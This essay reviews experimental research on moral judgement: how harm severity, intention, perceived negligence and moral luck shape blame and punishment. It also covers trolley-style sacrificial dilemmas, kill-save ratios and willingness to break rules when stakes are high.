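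Li and colleagues expected severe harm to make people rely less on intention and more on outcome. They tested this with 930 people, some of whom read that sushi gave co-workers diarrhoea and others that it gave them a life-threatening infection. When judging blame, only outsiders relied less on intention if the harm was severe, and neither they nor the other participants relied more on outcome. Even with severe harm, outcome did not seem to outweigh intention for outsiders, since the confidence intervals did not separate the two weights.

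Severity still affected blame, which was higher on average in the severe group. Everyone in that group read about the same near-fatal illness, so the weight of outcome within the group mostly reflects differences in how bad people thought the illness was. Li and colleagues also cite the idea of a severity threshold, above which strong emotion interferes with thinking about intentions. But the top of the rating scale limits how far blame for deliberate harm can rise, which could produce the same drop.

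The results for praise make the threshold explanation harder to accept. In one story, Fang Yuan's warning saves a restaurant customer either from an infected wound or from choking to death. People who imagined being the customer gave intention less weight when the benefit was larger, but outsiders did not, the opposite of the pattern for blame. Li and colleagues suggest that imagined victims already focus so much on the outcome that greater severity can't change how much they rely on intention. Yet imagined beneficiaries focused on the outcome about as much (0.52 for small benefits, against 0.54 for imagined victims of minor harm), and a larger benefit did change how much they relied on intention. With only two stories of each kind, some of these differences may be due to the particular stories used.

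The samples also limit the conclusions. Li and colleagues recruited participants through a Chinese survey platform, and the average age was around 22 in every experiment. Participants always read about the intention before the outcome, which may have led them to give intention more weight. Nobody in these stories harms one person to save another, so the results don't apply to overrides.

### When more harm makes little difference

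If severity matters as much as the leaf pile suggests, people should condemn an act much more when it does much more harm. *Dosage Distinguishes Impurity From Harm* (Rottman and Young, 2019) tested this with brief descriptions of acts in a low and a high "dose", such as throwing a small or large rock at a farm animal, or punching one person or twenty. For comparison, it included acts that people tend to find impure, such as eating a small or large amount of flesh from a corpse. In the first experiment, 177 US adults rated how wrong each act was from 0 to 100. The higher dose added an average of 14.6 points for harmful acts but only 4.2 for impure ones. When 81 other people rated both doses of every act, the increases were 12.0 and 2.9.

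Evidence that people discount someone's intentions isn't automatically evidence that they care more about the outcome. Earlier research had found that intentions matter less for impure acts than for harmful ones, and Rottman and Young found that outcomes matter less too. If people had a fixed amount of weight to divide between the two, outcomes should have mattered more for impure acts. Rottman and Young's explanation is that people treat impurity like contamination, where a trace is enough to spoil the whole.

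Even the 14.6 points for harmful acts are not a pure outcome effect, because a person who punches twenty people has chosen to do more than a person who punches one. Cynthia, by contrast, made the same choice whatever was in the leaves. This difference could explain why the dose affected ratings of wrongness, which in Cushman's experiments hardly depended on whether harm occurred.

Adetula, Forscher and colleagues, in *The Evaluation of Harm and Purity Transgressions in Africans*, repeated the work with 783 people in Burkina Faso, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Tanzania and found the same pattern, but with smaller differences. A higher dose raised the average wrongness rating, out of 100, from 79.3 to 84.8 for harmful acts and from 86.6 to 87.5 for impure acts. The ratings for impure acts had little room to rise, so the scale's upper limit may partly explain why dose affected them so little.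 Participants also rated the impure acts as almost as harmful as the harmful ones, so the comparison doesn't clearly separate impurity from harm.

Adetula and colleagues also reanalysed the American data, allowing sensitivity to dose to vary between people and between acts. The difference between harm and impurity was then no longer statistically significant in Rottman and Young's third experiment, which used very small doses, such as a thumbtack pushed one millimetre or one centimetre into someone's back. It remained clear when they pooled all three experiments.

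TUC's *multiple killers face lower penalties*, a summary by the British trade union federation, covers research by Nordgren and McDonnell on 136 court cases, in which juries awarded lower punitive damages when more people had been harmed. Perhaps many victims arouse less sympathy than one. The writer Ben Goldacre pointed out that cases with many victims may also involve larger companies, which can afford better lawyers and more easily deny responsibility. But he found it hard to rule out empathy, because the researchers had earlier run an experiment on the same question.

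Strong feelings might make people less sensitive to the amount of harm. *Is an eye truly for an eye?* (2025) describes two experiments in which participants judged two people who had done similar things, one on a larger scale than the other. Participants saw a bigger difference in moral responsibility between the two people when the acts were good than when they were bad, apparently because they relied more on feeling to judge the bad ones. If so, an upsetting harm could make judgement harsher overall and also reduce the difference people see between a bad harm and a worse one.

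People may also avoid saying that one harm is less bad than another because of how it would sound. In *Reluctance to Downplay Harm*, Geiser, Silver and Small asked 1,168 people how severely to punish the comedian Louis CK and the film producer Harvey Weinstein for sexual misconduct, on a scale from 0 to 10. People who judged CK first gave him 4.9 on average and Weinstein 7.8, while those who judged Weinstein first gave him 7.6 and CK 5.5. Judging Weinstein first thus reduced the gap from 2.9 points to 2.1, and the share who gave both men the same punishment rose from 6% to 17%. Most of the change came from CK's rating, which was higher after Weinstein's even though the comparison might have been expected to make CK look better.

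The wording of the question had a similar effect. In another of their experiments, participants compared pairs of cases, such as a drunk driver who killed three people and one who killed one. They were more likely to say that both drivers deserved equal punishment when asked which deserved *less* punishment than when asked which deserved *more*, although both questions require the same comparison.

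*Reluctance to Downplay*, a later paper on seven experiments with 6,075 US adults, attributes this asymmetry to worries about moral character. Calling one assault less serious than another can sound like excusing it. The asymmetry was larger when the judgement reflected on the judge's character and when condemning the offence seemed especially important, and observers' judgements of other people's characters followed a similar pattern. Similar ratings for a lesser and a greater harm therefore don't show that people think the two are equally bad. An experiment may also find a smaller outcome effect if everyone judges the death before the bruise than if they judge the bruise first.

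## Experiments that let people compare cases or rate the agent's care

People who read about only one accident can't compare their judgement with the one they would have made if the agent had been luckier. They may judge an agent harshly because the victim died, even if they don't believe luck should matter. Seeing both endings lets them decide whether it should, but they may give matching answers because different ones would look unfair. Researchers can also ask participants how careful the agent was, or tell them, and then measure how much of the outcome effect remains.

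### Two mothers and a bath

Kneer and Machery wrote a story about Anna, who is running a bath for her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand near the tub, leaves the room for five minutes, and comes back to find him drowned. Beth does exactly the same, but her son is still standing where she left him. In one experiment, 196 people each read about one of the mothers, and in another, 95 people read about both. The table gives the outcome effect in standard deviations, and the share of people who rated the mothers identically after reading about both.

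| Judgement | Effect among people who read one case | Effect among people who read both | Rated both mothers alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

Neither effect on permissibility was statistically significant. The 0.39 for blame is probably too high, since the test statistic printed beside it corresponds to about 0.30. All four effects were smaller when people could compare the mothers, and the remaining effects came from a minority of people. Only 13% distinguished between Anna and Beth on blame, while more than a third did on punishment.

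The pattern was similar for a toymaker who switches to a paint supplier that has had problems with lead and doesn't test the paint. In one version the paint contains lead and three children die, and in the other it doesn't and nobody is harmed. Among 254 people who each read only one version, the outcome effect was 1.07 for punishment and about a third of that for wrongness and blame. Of the 320 who read both, 83% blamed the two toymakers equally and 55% punished them equally.

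The experiments' design could explain some of this agreement. Participants always read the fatal version first, and the experiments by Geiser, Silver and Small on Louis CK and Harvey Weinstein suggest that this order can raise ratings of the less serious case. The rating scale also stopped at 7, so anyone who gave Beth a 7 could not rate Anna higher. When 566 other people each read about one mother and judged either wrongness or punishment, wrongness ratings averaged 6.00 if the boy drowned and 5.17 if he didn't. Punishment ratings were lower (4.60 and 3.15), which left more room for a difference.

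The upper limit can't be the whole explanation. When Kneer and Machery also asked 89 people to compare Anna with Beth, 87% agreed that Anna was just as blameworthy, but only 52% agreed that she deserved just as much punishment.

The order in which people read the cases can't explain the result either, because Skoczeń (2023), in *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, randomised the order and found much the same. In this study's story, a botanist injects acid into the soil around a neighbour's tree because it blocks her view. A few days later she changes her mind and injects an antidote, which either saves the tree or fails. Among 217 people who read one ending, the tree's death raised ratings of blame by 0.62 standard deviations and punishment by 0.79, but hardly affected ratings of wrongness. Among 73 who read both, the effects on blame and punishment fell to 0.20 and 0.31,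 and 83% blamed the botanist equally in both. The printed statistics imply slightly larger samples, so the exact figures are a little uncertain.

Skoczeń uses the results to question why the law treats completed crimes differently from attempts. The botanist repents in both versions, however, so the results don't cleanly test that distinction. People might well agree that a failed antidote shouldn't count against her and still want a gunman who kills to serve longer than one who misses. When 103 people compared the botanists directly, 82% agreed that they deserved the same punishment, against 52% for the two mothers. The botanist's victim was only a tree, and Skoczeń suggests that people may distinguish less when the harm is less serious.

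If participants were trying to be consistent, at least 23% of them were consistent about blame but not about punishment, since 87% blamed the two mothers equally and only 64% punished them equally. Many people also seem to hold equal blame as a principle before they see any cases. Kneer and Machery asked 121 people about two unnamed agents who do the same thing in the same frame of mind, where chance alone makes one of them cause a very bad outcome. About three quarters agreed that the two were equally blameworthy, and just over half agreed that they deserved equal punishment.

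Kneer and Machery think that people's comparative answers reflect their considered view and that their single-case answers are mistaken. In their opinion, this largely dissolves the philosophical puzzle of moral luck. Even if they are right, people who judge a real accident rarely see a matching case that ended differently, so the single-case effect is a better guide to how they will react.

### How a bad ending changes the perceived risk

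The 566 people who read about one mother also answered questions about what she knew and how likely an accident had been. The average estimate of that probability was 59% among those who read that the boy drowned and 47% among the rest. Kneer and Machery measured negligence by how strongly people agreed that the mother should have believed an accident was likely, and agreement was higher for Anna (5.72 out of 7) than for Beth (5.18). But people didn't think Anna had known any more than Beth.

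Kneer and Machery then ran a mediation analysis that accounted for the ratings of risk and negligence. In the toymaker story, the outcome still had a considerable effect on punishment, but no detectable effect on wrongness or blame. In the bath story, it also still had some effect on wrongness.

Researchers next tested whether changing the perceived risk would change the outcome effect. Kneer and Skoczeń report ten experiments with 2,043 people in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*. In the main story, a strawberry farmer houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. This year she spends the money for flood protection on refurbishing their kitchens. Either the river stays low, or a flood kills a worker and his two children. Different groups received different help in judging the farmer, and the table shows the outcome effect for each group, again in standard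 deviations.

| What participants saw | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| One ending | 0.70 | 1.18 |
| Two farmers side by side, one for each ending | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| One ending, after estimating the risk beforehand | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Both possible endings, and which one happened | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| One ending, and an expert's statement that the risk was 5% | 0.38 | 0.63 |

Kneer and Skoczeń repeated the experiments with a story about a man who speeds through a junction to test a repaired car. When they pooled the two stories, every kind of help reliably reduced the effect on punishment, and every kind except estimating the risk beforehand reduced the effect on blame. Making an estimate first apparently does little to stop people from revising it once they know the outcome.

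The group who read both possible endings rated only one farmer, so they had no second answer to match. Even so, the effect on blame was about half as large as the 0.94 found in a comparable group who read a single ending. A wish to give matching answers therefore can't explain the whole reduction that comes from knowing both endings.

The expert's statement gives the best evidence about mechanism because it changes the perceived risk directly. When the expert put the risk at 5%, risk estimates and negligence ratings no longer differed significantly between the endings. The effect on blame nearly halved in the flood story but fell by only about a quarter in the car story, from 0.52 to 0.40. So perceived risk probably accounts for some of the outcome effect on blame, but it's unclear how much. More than half of the participants who read the expert's statement still put the risk above 5%. Negligence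 ratings also still differed by 0.28 standard deviations, and an experiment with 169 people would miss a true difference of that size more often than not. The remaining effect on blame could come directly from the deaths or from lingering doubts about the farmer's care.

Kneer and Skoczeń believe the change in perceived risk is hindsight bias. Their main reason is that about 80% of the people who compared the two farmers gave them practically the same risk. They argue that if people saw a flood as real evidence about the risk, they would have rated the flooded farmer's risk higher even when comparing the two.

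This argument has a gap. For the driver who glances at a phone, correct reasoning gave a risk of about 9.2% after a collision and 5.3% after a safe arrival. But suppose people learn that two drivers glanced at their phones at the same junction, and that one hit a cyclist and the other didn't. Both outcomes are evidence about both drivers, so the estimate should be about 9.1% for each. People who learn sensibly from outcomes should therefore rate the two drivers alike once they know both outcomes.

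Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, make a related point about the homeowner who shoots a presumed intruder. Readers may not consider that the intruder could be anyone but a burglar until they read at the end that he was the daughter's boyfriend.

The two explanations differ on which driver's rating should change when people compare cases. If people are learning from outcomes, seeing the collision should make them harsher on the lucky driver, whose estimated risk rises from 5.3% to 9.1%. If hindsight makes people overestimate the risk after a collision, seeing the safe arrival should make them more lenient towards the unlucky driver. Comparing each driver's average rating across the two designs would help distinguish the explanations, provided the order of the cases was random.

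### Telling people how careful the agent was

In Nobes and Martin's leaf-pile experiments, different versions of the story described Cynthia as reckless, negligent or not negligent, or gave no information about her care. In the first experiment, 80% of those who read that she was negligent or reckless and had killed the children sent her to jail for at least a few weeks. Only 5% did so when she was just as careless but hit sticks, and 34% did so when she was not negligent but the children died. In the second experiment, which had 341 people and no reckless version, the corresponding figures were 83%, 0% and 18%.

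For most participants, severe punishment required both carelessness and a death. With care in place of intention in the formula for judgement, the interaction *d* was positive for punishment, because Cynthia's care made little difference to her punishment when she hit sticks but a large difference when the children died. The deaths made people give more weight to how she had behaved, which is the opposite of discounting.

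Blame depended much more on Cynthia's care. The figures below, from the second experiment, show how much of the variation in each judgement a factor explained, after setting aside what the other factors explained.

| Judgement | Stated care | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Blame | 48% | 7% |
| Wrongness | 39% | 11% |
| Punishment | 26% | 55% |

When people assigned blame, they gave far more weight to their assessment of the agent than to the outcome, even though the outcomes ranged from broken sticks to two dead children. The outcome mattered most for punishment. A story that varied the agent's care more widely, perhaps by including a driver who was racing a friend, might narrow that gap.

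When the story gave no information about Cynthia's care, people rated her almost as negligent as when it said she was negligent. This affects how to interpret older experiments that didn't say how careful the agent was. Nobes and colleagues suggest, for example, that people blamed Cushman's sculpture student for the burned hand because they assumed she hadn't checked whether the heat could reach it.

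Nobes and colleagues also ran two experiments about the homeowner. In the first, 300 people read that he killed either a burglar or the boyfriend, using either a gun or a baseball bat. On scales from 0 to 10, killing the boyfriend rather than the burglar raised ratings of punishment by 2.00 points, wrongness by 1.76 and blame by 1.12. Among people who thought the homeowner equally negligent and equally intent on killing, the estimated effects on punishment and wrongness were close to zero, and killing the boyfriend lowered blame by an estimated 0.59 points.

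Here even punishment showed no direct effect. Nobes and colleagues think this was because killing a burglar is also a bad outcome, so in the second experiment the burglar ran away unharmed. They also added a version where the homeowner had no weapon and only called out, which startled the visitor, who fell down the stairs. The 241 participants rated how severe the outcome was, and each extra point of severity went with 0.44 points more punishment. More than half of this (0.24) remained after allowing for negligence, intention and how far the homeowner had caused the outcome. For blame, the increase was 0.35 points, and only 0.07 remained after the same adjustment, which was not statistically significant.

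The unarmed homeowner resembles the careful driver, the case on which the psychological models disagree. People rated his negligence at 1.3 out of 10, compared with 5.1 for the bat and 7.0 for the gun. Whether the boyfriend died or the burglar escaped made no significant difference to how much people punished or blamed him, or how wrong they judged his action, which counts against a simple direct effect of outcomes. This evidence isn't conclusive, because only about 80 people read this version, and Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis had earlier found slightly more blame for an unarmed homeowner when the victim was innocent. Some people also chose jail for Cynthia when the story described her as not negligent. They may have responded to the deaths alone, or they may have thought that driving through a leaf pile is always careless.

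### Does negligence come before blame?

Random assignment shows that the ending changed ratings of both negligence and blame, but not that the change in negligence ratings caused the change in blame ratings. If blame comes first, as in Alicke's culpable control model, a mediation analysis could still make negligence appear to explain the blame.

The same would happen if participants hardly distinguished "negligent" from "blameworthy". Comparing people who gave equal ratings of negligence would then remove most of the difference in blame, whatever produced it. In Nobes and Martin's second experiment, each extra point of perceived negligence went with 0.86 points more blame.

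The order of the questions doesn't show whether judgements of negligence explain the moral judgements. Kneer and Machery asked about negligence after the moral judgement, Kneer and Skoczeń asked about it before, and Nobes and colleagues randomised the order. The results were broadly similar, but people could have formed both judgements while reading the story, before answering either question.

Nobes and colleagues accept that the ratings of negligence and blame are only correlated and that each may influence the other. They argue that negligence probably comes first, partly because changing the weapon changed both perceived negligence and the moral judgements. That is good evidence that carelessness increases blame, but weaker evidence that a bad outcome increases blame by making the agent seem negligent. They also report that a statistical model with negligence first did better than one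 with blame first, but such comparisons can't establish the order, since either order could produce the same correlations.

In their first experiment, the victim's identity explained 19% of the variation in perceived negligence but only 4% of the variation in blame. This seems hard to reconcile with culpable control. If people had blamed the homeowner first and then adjusted their view of his negligence to justify the blame, it would be odd for that view to change so much more than the blame did.

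The direct effect on punishment has a different weakness, because a single rating measures only roughly how negligent a participant thinks someone is. Some of the deaths' effect through judgements of negligence will therefore look direct. But the same problem would affect blame. In the first leaf-pile experiment, 4.54 of the 5.35 points that the deaths added to punishment looked direct, compared with a negligible 0.13 of the 0.94 points they added to blame. Imprecise ratings of negligence are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

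### A more decisive experiment

To find out whether outcomes affect blame only through judgements of negligence, researchers would need to control both the outcome and what people believe about the risk. Suppose a driver passes a junction where everyone, including the driver, knows the chance of hitting someone. That chance is one in a thousand in some versions of the story and one in ten in others, and the drive ends in a near miss, a bruised cyclist or a dead cyclist. Each participant would read one of the six versions. Separate groups would rate negligence, blame and punishment, so that no participant could adjust one answer to justify another.

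If bad outcomes increase blame by making the agent seem more negligent, a death should add no blame when the stated risk is held constant. A death usually raises people's estimates of the risk, and raising the stated risk by the same amount should add about as much blame as a death usually does. If a death still added blame but the group rating negligence saw no difference, something other than negligence would have to explain the effect. Comparing the death with the bruise would help show whether worse harm adds more blame.

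Such an experiment would need about 400 people per group to detect a leftover effect of 0.2 standard deviations four times out of five, or roughly 7,200 people for six versions and three judgements. Some additional participants should read both endings but rate only one driver, and others should rate both. If people judged the drivers alike only when they had to rate both, the likely reason would be a wish to be consistent.

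## Dilemmas in which causing harm would prevent worse harm

A driver who runs a red light to get a bleeding passenger to hospital knowingly puts cyclists at risk for the passenger's sake, whereas nobody in the accident stories was trying to prevent something worse. Psychologists mostly study such choices with sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people only by harming one. Participants usually say whether the act would be permissible or whether the person should do it, so we can't infer from their answers how much they would blame the agent afterwards. The story states what each option will lead to, so luck is supposed to play no part.

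### One harmed to save five

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the best-known dilemma in 1967, and Judith Thomson later extended it. A runaway trolley is about to kill five men on the track ahead. In one version, a bystander can pull a lever to divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In another, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept pulling the lever but not pushing the man, even though either act would kill one person and save five.

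Philosophers often explain this by the doctrine of double effect, which holds that intending a harm can be worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. The death of the man on the side track is a side effect of diverting the trolley, whereas the footbridge plan works only if the trolley hits the large man. If that is the explanation, the agent's intention changes the moral judgement even when the same number of people are killed and saved. But pushing also involves bodily force, and it acts on the victim instead of the trolley, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of intention.

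*Your Money or Your Life* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2013) tested whether the pattern holds when no lives are at stake. Each of the 546 participants read one version of a story in which a visitor to a mine sees the trolley coming. In each version, the five people and the one person faced the same harm. The table shows the share of participants who said acting would *not* be morally wrong.

| Harm to each person | Pulling the lever | Pushing |
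|---|---|---|
| Death | 85% | 18% |
| Loss of legs | 86% | 23% |
| Broken legs | 89% | 28% |
| Severe bruising | 83% | 14% |
| Crushed phones and laptops | 92% | 70% |

Whenever people would get hurt, changing how Peter caused the harm changed approval by more than 60 percentage points, but reducing the harm from death to bruises made no reliable difference.

Severity can still matter despite this result, because Gold and colleagues changed the severity of the harm caused and the harm prevented together. Even if a death is a thousand times as bad as a bruise, five deaths are only five times as bad as one death, just as five bruises are five times as bad as one. Severity matters a great deal when only one of the two harms changes. Gold and colleagues describe an experiment by John Mikhail in which pulling a lever would save five million dollars' worth of railway equipment but kill a man. None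 of the participants thought pulling it was permissible. Trémolière and De Neys, in *Methodological concerns in moral judgement research*, also argue that the severity of harm shapes moral decisions, and present this as a problem for the usual methods. An experimenter who uses only dilemmas about deaths can't tell whether people object to causing harm or to killing in particular.

The last row of the table is hard to interpret because the harm is less serious (a crushed laptop instead of a bruised miner) and Peter also pushes a rucksack instead of a person. A second study with about 400 people helps to separate these two differences. A faulty camera in a Finnish sauna is about to show five naked bathers on the internet. Peter can switch the broadcast to a camera in another sauna, which has one person in it, or push a sixth person in front of the lens. When each person exposed would lose a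 £10,000 contract, only 33% thought it acceptable to push someone, although the harm was purely financial. The figure was 43% if they would lose their jobs, 22% if they would suffer extreme distress and 20% if religious extremists would kill them. The stories differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but 70% probably accepted pushing the rucksack partly because Peter didn't have to push a person.

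Judgements like these may also be a poor guide to what people do. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2015), in *Do as I say, don't do as I do*, found that differences in moral judgement did not lead to different decisions in trolley problems with real consequences.

### How many lives for how many

If raising both harms together makes little difference, the balance between them may be what counts. Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond killing one to save five*, distinguished two ways of measuring it. One is the difference between the lives saved and the lives ended, and the other is the ratio:

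R = lives saved / lives ended

When the outcome is uncertain, the number of people saved and the number killed are each multiplied by their probability. A plan that will certainly save two people but has a 2% chance of killing one has an expected ratio of lives saved to lives lost of 2 / 0.02 = 100, the same as a plan that kills one person to save a hundred.

In the first experiment, 110 people each read about one plan to save people from a terrorist attack. They rated whether someone should carry it out, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should).

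| Plan | Expected ratio | Average rating | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 99 to save 100 | 1.01 | −2.2 | 27% |
| Kill 1 to save 2 | 2 | 0.1 | 48% |
| Kill 1 to save 100 | 100 | 2.2 | 80% |
| 2% chance of killing 1 to save 2 | 100 | 2.0 | 81% |

Killing 99 people to save 100 and killing one to save two both leave one more person alive than doing nothing would, yet participants rated the second plan more than two points higher. They treated the two plans that saved 100 people for each person killed almost identically.

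Ryazanov and colleagues then kept the ratio of people saved to people killed at two and varied the numbers. Average ratings were −0.2 for killing one to save two, 0.0 for killing ten to save twenty, and 0.3 for killing a hundred to save two hundred. With 135 participants, the data are compatible with a rise of up to about 1.6 points between the smallest plan and the largest, so scale may matter somewhat. Still, multiplying both numbers by a hundred changed the ratings less than improving the ratio did.

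A second test of scale, with 129 people, used a more detailed story. Bob can destroy a missile heading for an occupied house, but the explosion will kill people standing in a field below. Here too scale made no detectable difference, though the average ratings were much higher, at around 2. Ryazanov and colleagues relate the higher ratings to earlier findings that people are more willing to act in concrete situations than in abstract ones. Another possible reason is that the terrorist plan required a bystander's death, while the people in the field die as a side effect. In that case, the agent's intention would again be affecting the verdict while the ratio stayed the same.

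The ratio also lets us describe the driver's choice more exactly. Suppose running the light has a one in a thousand chance of killing a cyclist and raises the passenger's chance of survival by ten percentage points. The expected ratio is then 0.1 / 0.001 = 100, which most of these participants would presumably accept. But in their later studies, Ryazanov and colleagues found that people followed the expected ratio closely when the killing was uncertain and departed from it when the saving was uncertain. People may therefore not count the ten-point improvement as a tenth of a life saved.

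Ryazanov and colleagues think their results fit threshold deontology, the view that a rule against harming people holds until enough good is at stake. Someone who cared only about the number of survivors would approve of every plan in the table, and someone who never allowed killing would approve of almost none. But a simple weighing of harms could produce the same answers. Suppose a judge counts each death the agent causes as equal to *k* deaths the agent could prevent. The judge will approve whenever

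lives saved − k × lives ended > 0

which is the same as saying that R must be greater than *k*. With *k* = 5, the judge would refuse to kill one to save two, or a hundred to save two hundred, but would kill one to save ten. A threshold set by the ratio is thus mathematically the same as giving extra weight to harm that the agent causes. The experiments can't show whether people apply a rule until it gives way or weigh the two harms from the start.

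The rising averages don't show that everyone has a similar threshold. About half of the participants who read about killing one person to save two favoured it, and a fifth of those who read about killing one to save a hundred did not. Since each person read only one plan, the averages could rise mostly because people differ in how much extra weight they give to killing.

*Efficient Kill–Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism* (Trémolière and Bonnefon, 2014) reports that accepting a killing can become effortless when it saves enough people, such as 500 for one. The researchers tested this by distracting or hurrying participants in three experiments. Ryazanov and colleagues object that in some of the scenarios everyone would die if the agent did nothing, including the person the agent could kill. Killing that person shortens their life only slightly,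 so it causes less harm than the kill–save ratio implies.

Participants don't always believe the outcomes stated in a dilemma. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination* reports seven studies, with 968 people, in which participants substituted their own estimates of what would happen. If someone thinks a falling man has only a 20% chance of stopping a trolley, pushing him saves an expected one life (a fifth of five) and ends one, so the ratio of lives saved to lives lost is one instead of five. Some of the reluctance to push may therefore be doubt about whether it would work.

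### Breaking a rule when a lot is at stake

People can think an act breaks a rule and still think it is the right thing to do. Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, showed this partly by replacing the victims with teacups. In one story, Susie's mother has forbidden her to break any of the cups on the counter. A toy truck is about to crush five of them, and Susie can stop it only by throwing a sixth. According to Gold and colleagues, 92% of participants said it was "all-in permissible" for her to throw it. Their approval is easy to understand because the mother owns all the cups and presumably prefers losing one to losing five, whereas a man pushed off a footbridge to save five others gets nothing in return.

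In another experiment, Nichols and Mallon found that people distinguish between whether an act breaks a moral rule and whether it is wrong, all things considered. They propose that the overall verdict depends on moral rules, emotional responses and an assessment of costs and benefits. On this account, someone can accept killing one person to avert a catastrophe and still think that it breaks the rule against killing. This resembles an override, but the judgement that stays the same is about the act, and participants could still have thought better or worse of the person who did it.

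In *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making*, Bartels (2008) tried to strengthen each side of this conflict. Participants read 14 dilemmas. The standard version put six people at risk, a "catastrophe" version put 20 at risk, and a "vivid" version described the harmful act in more upsetting terms. Bartels reports that judgements depended on how strongly people agreed with rules against harming and on whether a dilemma drew attention to the rule or to the consequences. This leaves some doubt about whether larger stakes give people a better reason to break the rule or simply draw attention away from it.

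Some people refuse to cause harm whatever the stakes. Bartels describes an earlier experiment in which opening a dam would save 20 species of fish upstream but kill two species downstream. Some participants would not cause the loss of even one species to save the 20. But such refusals may depend on how the choice is presented. In two other studies, Bartels asked about public policies that would harm a resource to prevent greater harm to it. When participants judged a policy on its own, their approval depended on how firmly they held the rule against causing such harm. When they judged it beside the alternative, their approval depended on the total harm, and it no longer mattered whether the policy caused the harm or merely allowed it. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues found that people's ranking of two sacrificial acts could reverse when the question was put differently.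 As with the two mothers and the bath, the effect of severity may be smaller or larger depending on the study's design.

Most emergencies involve rule-breaking much less serious than killing someone, such as jumping a queue, damaging a neighbour's property or ignoring a closing time. In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2024) note that people in earlier studies of queue-jumping and property violation used several kinds of reasoning about such exceptions. People may weigh the consequences, ask what would happen if everyone in the same position did the same, or imagine what those affected would agree to.

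Wu and colleagues asked when people use these methods instead of following the rule, which is easier. They were testing a theory from *Resource rational contractualism*, which holds that people organise their moral thinking around agreements that benefit everyone. Working out what everyone would agree to takes effort, so people usually rely on simpler methods such as rules. If the theory is right, they will make the extra effort when a better decision would be worth it, which happens more often when the stakes are high.

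The experiment had 200 participants, 50 in each of four groups. Two groups read about an urgent-care doctor with ten patients in a queue. The symptoms ranged from low to medium severity for one group and from medium to high for the other, and the first patient in line was never the sickest. On a scale from 1 to 7, the acceptability of treating the first patient first fell from 5.6 to 4.0 when the symptoms were worse, while the acceptability of treating someone else first rose from 4.2 to 5.4. More people in the group with worse symptoms also said, in their own words, that the doctor should start with a sicker patient.

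The other two groups read about a mysterious stranger who offers Hank money to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue. When the offer rose from $50,000 to $5 million, the acceptability of painting the doors rose from 4.4 to 5.3, while the acceptability of refusing fell only from 6.4 to 5.9. This drop was statistically significant only because Wu and colleagues had predicted its direction and used a one-sided test. When asked how Hank should share the larger sum, a noticeable group of participants gave the neighbours half, as we would expect if they had imagined Hank bargaining with the neighbours.

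These results show that people are more willing to set aside a rule when more is at stake. They are weaker evidence that people switched to a more effortful way of thinking, because Wu and colleagues measured neither effort nor time. People who weighed the queue against the patients' needs in both versions could also have given these answers, because worse symptoms would count for more. Wu and colleagues suggest testing this further by imposing time limits or encouraging people to think for longer.

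The queue results also seem to conflict with the trolley results. Increasing the harm on both sides hardly changed judgements in the dilemmas about miners and terrorist plots, but making every patient sicker did change them, even though the gap in severity between the first patient and the sickest stayed the same. One explanation is that "first come, first served" is a convention for sharing out the doctor's time, and people give it up more easily than a rule against hurting someone. Another is that equal steps in severity are not equally important morally, since waiting does little harm to a patient with a sprain but may kill one with a heart attack.

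### Imminence without severity

The patient with the heart attack is worse off than the patient with the sprain and has less time. Most dilemmas combine this severity and urgency with a third feature, the lack of any other way to help. The miners in Peter's story will die within moments unless he pulls the lever, and he has no other way to save them. People who accept pulling the lever might be responding to any of these features.

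Researchers have often varied severity, and there is some evidence about how a lack of alternatives affects judgement. Berman and Kupor (2020) found that people may refuse a trade when they can avoid causing any harm, but find the same trade desirable when every option causes some. A driver who could brake and hit nobody is therefore in a different position from one who can only choose whom to hit, even if the numbers are the same. Peter, unlike the second driver, can avoid causing harm himself by letting the five die.

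There is almost no direct evidence on the effect of imminence alone. None of these experiments varied how soon the threatened harm would arrive while keeping its size, its probability and the available alternatives fixed. Claims that people excuse harmful acts because an emergency is *immediate* therefore rest mostly on scenarios in which something else differed as well.

Research on business ethics has examined both the severity and the urgency of harm. In 1991 the management scholar Thomas Jones proposed that ethical decisions depend partly on the "moral intensity" of the issue. Its six components include the magnitude of the consequences and their temporal immediacy, meaning how soon they begin. A drug that harms 1% of its users within days has greater immediacy than one that harms 1% of them after twenty years. The meta-analysis *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart,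 Harrison and Treviño, 2010) linked both components to fewer unethical choices, so people seem more reluctant to do something wrong at work when they expect the harm to be greater or to come sooner.

But immediacy in Jones's sense usually describes the harm that an act would *cause*, whereas the imminent harm in an emergency is the one that the act would *avert*. The first kind of immediacy gives a manager a reason not to sell the drug, while the second gives a driver a reason to run the light. The studies in the meta-analysis also mostly concern people's own choices, and a person may refuse to do something at work yet be quite lenient towards a colleague who did it. For both reasons, the studies can't be used to measure how much urgency excuses someone who causes harm.

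An example from the philosopher Peter Unger, which Gold and colleagues describe, shows why people might suspect that imminence matters. Most of us would think it seriously wrong for a driver to let a bleeding stranger lose a leg to avoid $5,000 of damage to the car's upholstery. We tend not to think it wrong to ignore a charity's request for $100 that would save 30 children's lives. The donation would prevent far more harm for far less money, so the difference in judgement can't come from severity. But the stranger is also nearby, visible and dependent on this one driver, and any of those facts might explain the reaction just as well as the urgency of the injury does.

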